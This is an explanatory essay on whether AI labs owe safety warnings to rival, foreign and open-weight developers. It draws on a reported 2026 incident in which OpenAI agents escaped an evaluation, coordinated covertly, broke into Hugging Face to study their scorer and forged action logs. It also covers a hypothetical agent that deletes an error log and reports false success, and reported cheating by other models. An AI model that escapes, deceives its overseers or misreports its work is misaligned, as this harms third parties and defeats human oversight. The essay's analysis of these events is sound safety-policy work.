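# Whether AI developers owe safety warnings to foreign, adversary-state and open-weight developers

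## What might be shared, and with which developers?

A safety finding is anything a developer learns about how AI systems fail, how to detect the failure or how to prevent it. Companies train their AI systems by broadly similar methods, so a fault that one company finds in its own model may well exist in its competitors' models too. Those competitors include startups with a dozen staff, developers that publish their models for anyone to download, and developers in China, which the United States government treats as a strategic rival. People in AI governance disagree about whether the company that made the finding owes them any of it. Supporters of wide sharing argue that a dangerous AI system threatens everybody, whoever built it. Opponents worry that safety knowledge also helps developers build stronger systems, and that a rival, or the state behind it, will use it that way.

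Each side can be right about a different kind of "safety knowledge", because the term covers anything from a one-line alert to a folder of training data. An incident in the summer of 2026 produced examples of nearly everything in between.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents run by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, such as by running code. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skill on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which the agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of hidden text. Some of the exercises were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises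 that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and offline. Agents that were stuck found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and they also used it to reach the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI's offices for six days. The resulting *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the automated scorer for their exercises worked. On 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised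 the alarm on 19 July, by which time the agents had also got deep into OpenAI's own research systems.

The agents also tried to hide what they had done. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions, so they built tools that made one command appear in the record while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. Every case it saw was a small trial, but it could not rule out having missed subtler forgeries. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent got its answer.

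Other developers had reason to study all this, because OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a reward when it succeeds and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, agents probed hidden files and grading code more and more often, and the training reinforced the habit. OpenAI thinks the illicit messaging came from exercises that taught agents to work in teams. Its competitors also use reinforcement learning and build teams of agents.

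There is some evidence that other developers have related problems. Nine days after OpenAI publicly admitted its part, its American rival Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes Claude models gaining access to the real systems of three organisations during tests, and urges other laboratories to check their own records. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the three incidents. The parallel with OpenAI is loose, because OpenAI's agents had forced their way out, whereas Anthropic blamed badly configured test environments that an outside supplier ran, and its models had been told there was no internet connection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*,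 reports that a leading Chinese model also cheated and violated instructions when the security company Irregular tested it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concludes that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A frontier company, or frontier developer, is one that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability.

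According to OpenAI's account, a team inside the company saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a server outage in early July did not know about the board. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. If a warning can get lost between two teams in one company, it is unlikely to reach a foreign competitor unless someone deliberately sends it.

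### Five kinds of finding

OpenAI's findings came out in pieces, which went to different audiences. What recipients can do with the information depends heavily on which piece they receive.

- A warning is a notice that a hazard exists and what triggers it, without the remedy or the underlying technical detail. A message to other laboratories that agents on impossible exercises may break out through the package server would be one.
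- An incident report is an account of a particular failure, covering what the system did, in what order, and how people responded. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is an example, with a chronology of key technical events and a plan of action.
- A test is a procedure for finding out whether a given system has the fault. After the incident OpenAI built one that measures how readily a model will compromise the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym.
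- A safety technique is a method that makes an AI system less dangerous or more controllable. OpenAI's new test showed that running a model with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT can cut such behaviour more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works. They were not running on these tests, and the company calculates that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.
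- Raw evidence is the material underneath the conclusions, such as training details, reward formulas and full transcripts. OpenAI let METR study over a thousand unredacted transcripts on its premises but, citing intellectual property, allowed it to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

The list runs only roughly from what reveals least to what reveals most, because a careless incident report can contain enough detail to help an attacker, and a technique may fit in one sentence. Recipients also don't always need the later items. Anthropic could search its own transcripts for escapes without seeing any of OpenAI's code, since knowing what to look for was enough to begin.

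Some AI companies already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Progress Update* describes protocols for exchanging information about flaws in AI models, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Most of the world's AI developers do not belong to the Forum.

### Who the other developers are

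Small startups are the largest group of outsiders. Many adapt someone else's model or copy training methods from published work, and few have a team that studies how models fail.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet.

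Companies in allied states, such as Mistral AI in France, are foreign competitors whose governments cooperate with the finder's government. Companies in adversary states answer to a government that the finder's government treats as a strategic rival. The label is relative, so American companies are in an adversary state from a Chinese laboratory's perspective, just as Chinese companies are from an American laboratory's.

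A single company can belong to several of these groups. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, so an American laboratory willing to warn open-weight developers but not Chinese ones will often be dealing with a company that is both. One example is Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Zhipu's model GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Open-weight developers also include large American companies such as Amazon, which publishes the weights of its Ergo model.

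Membership in these groups can also change within days. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, first offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro only as an online service. On 23 October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot released them on 4 November. A warning in the last week of October would have reached the company while it could still withhold the weights.

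### How far behind they are

Other developers are only months behind the frontier, so a laboratory can't take its time over warning them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index of capability. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out.

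The gap is wider in hacking, the skill that caused the damage in July. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate: 160 for GLM-5.3, against 157 for OpenAI's best model in March, 162 for one of its April models and 171 for the closed leaders in October. They caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own evaluations of two slightly older Chinese models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

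It is less clear that the gap is closing in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

All these figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The model that did most of the damage in July was private, and OpenAI never meant to release it. A leading laboratory may therefore encounter a new kind of failure in a system that no outsider can examine, and its competitors will not hear of it unless the laboratory tells them.

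If failures emerge as models become more capable, a warning could be useful to the best open-weight developers for roughly three to seven months. This is a rough inference. A failure caused by a training method could appear much sooner at any company that has already copied the method.

### Duty, permission and prohibition

A developer does wrong by staying silent if it has a duty to share, and by sharing if it has a duty to withhold. If it is merely permitted to share, it wrongs nobody either way.

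Showing that a warning would be generous, or would do some good, supports a permission to send it but doesn't establish a duty. A duty requires a reason why silence would be wrong even when it is easier. Similarly, nearly all disclosure carries some risk, and a small risk is not enough to justify a prohibition. Duties also vary in strength, and a real duty to warn might give way if warning were dangerous enough.

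A laboratory might owe a warning to a rival company itself, or to the people whom the rival's product could hurt. If the duty is to the rival, the rival has grounds for complaint when no warning comes. If the duty is to those people, warning the rival is only a way to protect them. The difference matters when the rival has behaved badly, because its misconduct may weaken its own complaint but can hardly weaken that of the people at risk.

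The law can forbid a disclosure that morality would otherwise require, or require one that a company would rather not make. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) separates voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, which it describes as a formal notification. A company may therefore share information with its peers every month and still fail to file a legally required report, or file every report without telling other developers anything.

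### The hidden-failure case

An invented example shows how these distinctions combine. Suppose an American frontier developer is studying a recipe for training agents that much of the industry uses. The agent works through a long task, then writes an account of what it did. An AI reviewer grades the account, and training reinforces the behavior that earned high grades. Accounts that mention failed steps get slightly lower grades, so over many thousands of rounds the agent learns to leave the failures out.

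The results look good. Reviewers see fewer errors each week, and the agent seems to be getting more reliable. Then an engineer asks it to move forty payroll files to a new system. Three of them fail to copy, and the agent deletes the error log and reports that the job is done. The laboratory investigates and finds the same habit in every agent it has trained with the recipe. No customer has used those agents yet, so there is no outside harm to describe in an incident report. It does hold four other things:

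- a warning, two sentences long, that agents trained with this recipe hide failed steps from reviewers, most often on long tasks;
- a test of two hundred tasks, each with a planted step that cannot succeed, which compares the agent's account with an independent log and counts the planted failures that the account leaves out;
- a fix, which gives the reviewer the independent log, takes marks away for an omission and takes none away for a failure that the agent admits;
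- the internal evidence, consisting of training logs, the exact reward formula, transcripts and comparisons across models of different sizes, from which an expert could confirm the finding and also learn a great deal about how the laboratory trains its models.

Three other companies use the recipe. One is a twelve-person startup that sells an accounting agent, another is a well-funded French competitor, and the third is a Chinese company that will publish its newest model's weights in six weeks. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

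## Why might a warning be owed even to an enemy?

The Chinese company in the hidden-failure case will publish its model in six weeks. Its agents probably report success when they have failed, and so far only the American laboratory knows. The laboratory may have no reason to like this company. It may even suspect it of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, using the laboratory's own models without permission. The argument for warning it anyway starts from the people who will use its agents:

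1. A hidden fault in a rival's AI system threatens people outside the company that built it.
2. The laboratory that found the fault can make the threat much smaller, at little cost, by telling the rival.
3. Anyone who can spare other people serious harm at little cost owes it to them to do so.
4. Those people's claim is no weaker because the rival has behaved badly or has its headquarters in an unfriendly country.
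5. So the laboratory owes it to those people to tell the rival.

The principle about sparing people harm is familiar. Someone who walks past a drowning child to avoid being late has done wrong, even though they didn't push the child in. The principle covers only serious harm, so developers don't owe competitors a warning about every bug.

The claim that a warning is only a small burden is easier to attack. A two-sentence warning takes minutes to write, but the laboratory will want a lawyer to read it and must admit that its own agents had the fault. The laboratory also gives up an advantage, since a competitor whose agents lose payroll files will lose customers. That advantage shouldn't count for much, because a laboratory that stays quiet to keep it is hoping to profit from damage to strangers that it could have prevented. Helping the rival build more powerful systems would be a more serious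 drawback. If a warning did that to a dangerous degree, the argument for giving it would fail.

The argument would hold for a fault that threatened only one town, so it doesn't depend on the broader claim that safety knowledge is a global public good, something that benefits people in every country.

### The company informed and the people protected

The laboratory sends the warning to the Chinese company but owes it to the people who would use the company's agents, so the company cannot waive the duty. If its managers told American competitors to stop sending alerts, a payroll clerk in Chengdu who relied on one of those agents would not have agreed to that.

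Under this argument, the company also has no claim of its own to the warning. Telling it is the quickest way to protect its users, because it can repair the agents before anyone downloads them. If something else would protect them better, the laboratory should do that. California's Supreme Court reached a similar position in the Tarasoff case, which concerned a psychotherapy patient who had threatened a woman and then killed her. In 1974 the court held that therapists must warn the person in danger. When it reheard the case in 1976, it described a duty to protect that person, which a therapist might meet by calling the police. Similarly, a laboratory that distrusted the Chinese company could tell a regulator or publish the warning, though publishing it would also alert anyone who wanted to exploit the fault.

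Sometimes warning the company could harm the people at risk. Suppose the laboratory had good evidence that the company wanted agents that conceal their failures, perhaps to pass a customer's inspection. Describing what triggers the concealment would help the company deceive the people the warning was meant to protect.

### Do compatriots come first?

So far the argument treats a payroll clerk in Chengdu and one in Ohio alike. Many people would say that an American company should put Americans first, and some philosophers agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* describes theorists who hold that a nation's shared culture permits, or even demands, partiality towards its members.

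In practice the clerk in Ohio may be at risk too. Once the Chinese company publishes its weights, a business in Ohio can download them as easily as one in Chengdu, so warning the company also protects Americans. A better test of the objection is a case where the company sells its agents only in China.

Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that states often have to treat foreigners better than their own citizens. A state may conscript its citizens, requisition their ships and let factories blow fumes over them, but international law forbids it to do the same to people in other countries. American law at the time capped a nuclear reactor operator's liability for an accident at $560 million. Goodin observes that the cap would not have limited what Canadians could recover if a reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada. He finds that duties not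 to harm are often stricter towards foreigners, while duties to help are usually stricter towards compatriots. He bases this on law, which he admits only roughly matches morality.

A warning normally counts as help, which would weaken the Chinese clerk's claim to one. But if a laboratory invented the faulty recipe and published it for others to use, its silence would leave strangers exposed to a danger it helped create, and the stricter duty not to harm would apply.

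Even if a warning counts only as help, it could still be owed to foreigners under Goodin's account of national duties. He thinks that everyone has general duties to everyone else, and that borders are a way of dividing up the work. Crowded beaches have lifeguards because a hundred rescuers would get in one another's way. Similarly, each state looks after its own citizens, which works as long as everyone has a competent protector. When someone's protector is unwilling or unable to act, responsibility for that person falls back on everyone else.

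The Chinese government cannot protect the clerk from a fault it has never heard of. By Goodin's reasoning, responsibility for the clerk then returns to the rest of the world, and only the laboratory can help. Goodin says the general duty to rescue a drowning swimmer falls on a particular person when only that person can help. This reasoning is much weaker if Chinese researchers are about to find the fault themselves.

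The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives special responsibilities more weight of their own than Goodin does. His lecture *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994) examines what people owe to those near to them and to strangers, as the world's economies and technology become more integrated even as group loyalties grow stronger. He also takes seriously the complaint that special responsibilities are unfair because they give people who already gain from belonging to a group a further advantage over outsiders. If leading laboratories warned only one another, they would be open to this complaint, since their customers probably have the best protection already.

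Loyalty to compatriots matters most when resources are scarce. *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* describes the usual conflict, in which A has scarce resources to give away and must choose between B, who has a special relationship with A, and C, who has none but is needier. A warning is not scarce, because the laboratory can send the same two sentences to the startup, the French competitor and the Chinese company without any of them receiving less. It could still put compatriots first by warning the American startup an hour before the Chinese company.

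A conflict arises only if warning the Chinese company would hurt Americans. Even then, giving priority to compatriots doesn't mean giving no weight to anyone else. Suppose that harm to an American counts ten times as much as the same harm to a foreigner, and that the warning would spare 2,000 people in China a serious loss. Silence would be justified only if the warning would cause more than 200 Americans a loss of the same size. A two-sentence notice about agents that hide failed steps is unlikely to do that, though sharing knowledge that could strengthen an army might.

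Cosmopolitans, who think that moral concern has no borders, would reject the tenfold weighting. Peter Singer (2004) argues in *Outsiders* that people are as obliged to help a stranger as to help a neighbour's child. He quotes a critic, Raymond Gastil, who objects that this view leaves no room for special ties. Singer accepts that distance can matter indirectly, because a helper may be less sure that help will arrive and do any good. An American laboratory faces this uncertainty when it warns a Chinese company, which may not believe the warning.

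Andreassen (2017), in *The distant moral agent*, argues that Singer's approach also needs a way to decide who should help. That is easy when only one laboratory knows about the fault. If five laboratories had found it, each could wait for another to speak, so they would do better to agree in advance on who sends the warning.

### May a company rank nations?

Goodin was writing about states, so his "we" means a political community acting through its government, not a company. Whether a company should put its home country first depends on where its duties come from. *Two approaches to stakeholder identification* (2004) discusses two views of this. One derives a company's special duties from its relationships with particular groups, while the other treats them as practical rules for dividing up duties that everyone has.

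If relationships are what matter, an AI company owes something extra to its staff, customers and investors, many of whom live abroad. A paying customer in Lyon has a closer relationship with the company than an American who has never used its products. If duties are instead divided by practical rules, protecting Americans from foreign threats is the American government's job. An AI company's natural job is to make its own products safe and to warn people about dangers it is well placed to notice.

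An American laboratory has good reasons to consult its government before warning a Chinese company. It relies on American courts, police and power stations, and it may sell to the armed forces. It has to obey American law, including any law that forbids it to send technical information to China, and the disclosure might affect national security. But these reasons don't give the laboratory the authority to decide that people in China matter less. It also competes with the Chinese company for customers, so it could easily deceive itself that it is staying silent out of patriotism when it is protecting its sales.

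### If a Chinese laboratory found the fault

The argument doesn't depend on a company's nationality, so it should also hold with the companies reversed. Suppose Zhipu, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, discovers that the recipe makes agents hide failed steps and knows that an American competitor is about to release an agent trained with it. Zhipu would owe the competitor's customers the same two-sentence warning. A clerk in Ohio who lost the payroll files could fairly ask why a company that knew about the fault had said nothing, and "our governments are rivals" would be a poor answer. Anyone who agrees should find it equally poor from an American company.

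The duty to warn doesn't depend on getting warnings back. If Chinese companies never warned American ones, their managers would have behaved badly, but the clerk in Chengdu would not have withheld a warning from anyone. A record of one-sided warnings is still relevant to the burden of warning, because a laboratory that tells everyone about faults and hears about none may fall behind less careful competitors, although occasional two-sentence warnings are unlikely to have that effect.

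Imagining the two countries' positions reversed reveals objections that amount to favouring one's own side, but it doesn't defeat an objection based on a real difference between them, such as the claim that the Chinese state can make its companies hand over whatever they learn.

### Warnings between hostile states

Governments have accepted duties to warn that apply even when relations are bad, and international judges have enforced one. In May 1946 an Albanian shore battery fired on two British cruisers in the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. In October Britain sent four warships through the channel, partly to find out whether Albania would fire again. Two struck mines, and 44 sailors died.

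The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, because it kept a close watch on the channel and the nearest mine lay 500 metres from its coast, so the Court did not need to establish who had laid them. Albania's own lawyer accepted that the country would be responsible if it had known in time to warn the ships.

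The Court held that Albania should have notified shipping in general about the minefield and warned the approaching warships. The judges based these duties partly on "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". They accepted that Albania might not have had time to notify all shipping if the mines had been laid only the night before. But a lookout post reported the warships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to warn them.

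Albania owed this warning to the navy of a hostile state, whose crews were at action stations and ready to shoot back, so the case is a strong precedent for warning an enemy. It is a weaker precedent for AI developers because the Court also relied on freedom of navigation and on every state's obligation not to let its territory be used against the rights of others. Albania controlled the water where the mines lay, but an American laboratory has no control over a Chinese company's agents. The Court's appeal to humanity applies more easily to developers, since it concerns anyone who knows of a danger and has time to give a warning.

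Five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). If a nuclear accident may send a significant amount of radiation across a border, the state responsible for the site must immediately tell every state that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then share what it knows about the cause and the release, along with weather data and the protective measures it is taking outside the site. The convention has no exception for unfriendly neighbours. It also requires each member to keep a contact point available at all times. An AI incident hotline between the United States and China would meet a similar need.

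The convention covers less than the hidden-failure case would require. A state has to report only accidents at facilities under its jurisdiction or control, and only when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to. The treaty doesn't require it to tell anyone about a design flaw it finds before an accident, even if its neighbours run reactors of the same design.

The American "duty to warn" is a closer match in one way, because it applies to dangers the government did not create. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 191 in July 2015. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015) explains that the duty begins when an intelligence agency obtains credible and specific information that someone is about to be intentionally killed, seriously injured or kidnapped.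 The agency must warn the intended victim or the people responsible for protecting the victim, and the duty covers foreigners as well as Americans.

The exceptions are broad. An agency may stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, intelligence sources, methods or operations. It also does not have to warn someone who already knows of the threat, whom it reasonably believes to be a terrorist or drug trafficker, or who is in danger only because they are taking part in an armed conflict. It may deliver a warning anonymously to protect a source.

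No statute appears to impose the duty, and outsiders have trouble checking whether agencies follow it. The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, noted that agencies must keep records of the warnings they give. Yet four agencies refused to say whether they had any such records about Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist killed in a Saudi consulate in 2018, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*, which collects documents from the institute's lawsuit on the matter. The directive was still on the Federation of American Scientists' list in July 2026 and was not marked as withdrawn.

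Between late December 2023 and March 2024, the United States used the policy to warn two hostile governments. CBS News' *Biden administration warned Iran before terror attack* (2024) reports that American officials privately told Iran of a terrorist threat a week before 3 January, when Islamic State suicide bombers attacked a memorial ceremony in Kerman. The bombs killed 95 people at the ceremony, which honoured Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom the United States had killed. Bertrand's *US secretly warned Iran before ISIS terror attack* adds that officials were at the time blaming Iran for attacks on American personnel by militias it backed. Iran denied receiving any warning, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update* (2024).

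On 7 March 2024, two years into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States warned Russia that Islamic State planned to attack concerts in Moscow. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* reports that the warning named Crocus City Hall but suggested an attack within days. Gunmen struck the hall on 22 March and killed more than 140 people. The Sun Journal explains that naming a target to an adversary is unusual because it can expose how American agencies got the information.

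Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Blame game* (2024) reports that Russian officials called the information too general, and that three days before the attack Putin had denounced the American embassy's public alerts as "blatant blackmail". *On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow* (2024), a statement by the United States Mission to the OSCE, says the warning was clear and detailed. In it, an American diplomat promised to keep alerting governments to terrorist plots "regardless of our relationship with the countries in question".

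These cases support the claim that people keep their right to a warning when their government is an enemy. But both attacks went ahead, so a warning may not work. The United States can also distrust an adversary's warnings. According to VOA's *US Invoked 'Duty to Warn' Ahead of Moscow Attacks* (2024), Russia warned the United States in 2011 about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother two years later. An American government review found that officials had failed to follow up the warning properly.

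A Chinese company might likewise suspect a trick, because a competitor could send such a message to delay the company's launch. Russia's security services had no easy way to confirm a report from foreign spies, but the company could test the warning by giving its own agent a task with an impossible step and seeing whether the agent admits the failure.

### From a warning to a remedy

The United States warned Russia without offering to help guard the concert hall. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said after the attack that there would be no security assistance between the two countries, VOA reports. The older duties have similar limits. Under the 1986 convention, a state that has a nuclear accident must describe it to its neighbours and, where practicable, answer their questions, but it doesn't have to send them medicine or clean-up crews. The obligations that the International Court of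 Justice placed on Albania were to notify and to warn. Britain swept the channel three weeks after the explosions, cutting 22 mines loose, and the Court ruled that sweeping it without Albania's consent had violated Albanian sovereignty.

The distinction between a warning and a remedy makes moral sense because a warning lets the recipient use its own resources. The Chinese company can postpone its release the day it is warned, go back to an older recipe or have its own engineers work on a fix. Once it knows about the fault and can act, it has the main responsibility for protecting its users. Sharing a remedy may also burden its owner far more than sharing a warning, and may reveal more about how the owner builds its systems.

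Whether the laboratory also owes the fix is therefore a separate question. If the Chinese company could devise one within a week, sending it would add little. If the company could neither repair the agents nor be persuaded to delay them, people would remain in danger after the warning, and the reasoning that required the warning would also support sending the fix. The laboratory would then have to consider how much harm the fix itself could do. American officials faced a graver version of this problem when they considered sharing coded locks for nuclear weapons.

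In the hidden-failure case, the fix is simple enough to describe in a sentence. Withholding it from a company whose users were in danger would be hard to defend, unless it also made that company's agents much more capable.

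## Is AI safety knowledge a global public good?

So far the case for warning the Chinese company has depended on one fault and the people it endangers. Scientists from China and the West have signed statements that make a much broader claim, that AI safety as a whole is a global public good. If that creates a duty to share, the American laboratory should tell every developer what it learns about safety, even when it cannot identify a particular person at risk.

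Economists call a good public if it is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning there is no practical way to stop anyone from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives international examples of each combination of these properties. An oil reserve is a private good because it is both rival and excludable. Ocean fish are a common good because each catch leaves fewer for others, but there is no practical way to keep others from fishing. A satellite network is a club good because it can serve many users at once, but its operator can deny people access. A stable climate is a public good because it is non-rival and non-excludable, and it is a global one because its benefits cross borders.

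### Knowledge and safety are separate goods

"AI safety" can mean knowledge of how to prevent harm or the absence of harm. The two properties apply differently to each.

Safety knowledge is non-rival, because a laboratory that learns why agents hide failed steps loses none of that knowledge when other companies learn it too. But the laboratory can easily exclude others by saying nothing. An unpublished finding is a club good, whether one laboratory keeps it on an internal server or the Frontier Model Forum's members share it only with one another. It becomes a public good when somebody publishes it. Calling an unpublished finding a public good therefore assumes that the laboratory will release it, which is the point in dispute.

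Blomquist and colleagues have a partial answer. They accept that companies can restrict safety knowledge for a while, but expect it to influence the whole field eventually because AI researchers tend to post papers and code openly. That is plausible over several years, but the Chinese company in the hidden-failure case will publish its model in six weeks, and safety knowledge can easily stay secret for longer than that.

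Whether the absence of harm is a public good depends on the harm. If no AI system helps start a pandemic, everyone benefits, including people who did nothing to prevent one, and nobody can exclude them. Hugging Face could not opt out of the consequences of OpenAI's test. Protection against lost payroll files is different because only the customers of careful companies have it. Companies can sell that kind of safety, so the market will supply some of it.

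The hidden-failure case, as described, is therefore a poor example of a global public good, even though the people threatened by the failure still have a claim to be helped. The public-good argument is more useful for dangers that reach people who never chose the product.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Public goods also differ in how individual contributions combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) observed that economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions. He also described a weakest-link rule, under which the amount available to everyone equals the smallest individual contribution, and a best-shot rule, under which it equals the largest.

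The economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems in a similar way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, since one successful attempt saves everybody. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the virus could spread again from the last country that still had it. Climate change depends on the sum of everyone's emissions.

AI safety has elements of all three. Discovery is mostly best-shot, because once one laboratory has worked out why agents hide failed steps, a second adds little by working it out again. Preventing a catastrophe is closer to weakest-link, because one developer that skips the precautions can undo the benefit of everyone else's. Blomquist and colleagues similarly class breakthroughs such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) as best-shot. They class basic safety capabilities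 and monitoring, which they want wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, as weakest-link. Safety standards depend on the combined effort of many parties, partly because developers may otherwise move to places with laxer rules.

AI safety is partly a best-shot good, because the best laboratory produces the knowledge, and partly a weakest-link good, because the danger may be greatest at the developer that knows least. Sharing matters because that developer can't use the knowledge unless it receives it.

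The temptation to free-ride also depends on the type of public good. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* tested the prediction that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot ones. The results strongly confirmed it when participants made their choices in turn. Someone who contributes little to a weakest-link good lowers the total to their own level and suffers for it, whereas once one person has provided a best-shot good, nobody else needs to contribute.

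This suggests that AI laboratories will be tempted to leave safety research to one another, while a careless developer has some incentive to catch up on precautions. But that incentive works only if the developer knows it is the weak link. The Chinese company believes its agents are reliable, and a warning would correct that belief.

### Four developers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it can matter who receives a safety technique. Suppose that four developers each have some chance of causing a global catastrophe over the next decade. Three careful ones have a risk of 1% each and a careless one has a risk of 10%. Suppose too that the risks are independent, so that trouble at one company makes trouble at another neither more nor less likely. The world escapes only if all four avoid disaster, so the joint risk is

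1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90) = 12.7%.

Now imagine a technique that halves the risk of any developer that adopts it.

| Who adopts the technique | Joint risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.7% |
| One careful developer | 12.2% |
| All three careful developers | 11.3% |
| The careless developer only | 7.8% |
| All four | 6.4% |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for real companies. In this example, giving the technique to the careless developer removes eleven times as much risk as giving it to one careful developer. It also removes more risk than making all three careful developers perfectly safe, which would leave a joint risk of 10%. If a careful developer invented the technique and kept it to itself, its own staff and customers would miss most of the protection the technique could have given them.

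The four developers' joint risk is close to 13%, the sum of their individual risks, because small independent risks nearly add up. This is not strictly a weakest-link situation, in which the joint risk would be the careless developer's 10% and nothing the other three did would change it. The example only just qualifies as one of the "weaker link" situations that Cornes (2007) analyses in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, of which Hirshleifer's weakest link is the extreme case.

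The main reason to help the careless developer is that it has more risk to remove. This assumes that the technique reduces risk proportionally. If it cut any developer's risk by half a percentage point instead of halving it, the joint risk would be about 12.2% whoever received it. A proportional effect is plausible when the careless developer lacks a basic precaution that the others already take, but less plausible for a sophisticated technique that needs a large safety team to run.

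The result does not depend much on the developers' risks being statistically independent. Suppose that all four developers use the same training recipe, and that any failure that would cause a catastrophe at a careful developer would also cause one at the careless developer. The joint risk would then be 10%. Halving the careless developer's risk would reduce it to 5%, while halving a careful developer's risk would leave it unchanged.

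A more serious problem is that the technique might change how the developers behave. The careless developer might take more risks because it feels safer, or the three careful ones might speed up because they face a stronger competitor. Speeding up would cancel the whole benefit if it raised each careful developer's own risk from 1% to about 2.8%.

The careless developer must also be willing to use the technique, and it may be careless because its managers have other priorities. Casper and Mindermann (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives for developers to adopt them. Sending the developers more research might have done little to prevent those incidents.

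Still, offering the technique to the careless developer can be worthwhile even if that developer is unlikely to adopt it. If it had a one-in-eleven chance of adopting the technique, the offer would reduce the joint risk by as much, on average, as giving the technique to a careful developer that was certain to adopt it. Because knowledge is non-rival, the inventor can offer it to both. The calculation leaves out any harm from sharing, which could occur if the technique also made the careless developer's AI more powerful.

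### Do laboratories hold safety research back?

If safety knowledge is a public good in the economic sense, laboratories will probably share less of it than would be best for everyone, because they do the work of writing up a finding while others receive much of the benefit.

There is some evidence that AI companies leave safety research unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the research training programme MATS, collects public comments and private conversations with current and former laboratory staff. It quotes Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work isn't published and that he had seen more work on practical problems, such as abuse and bioweapons, than on theoretical ones. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said, by contrast, that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, a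 former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks.

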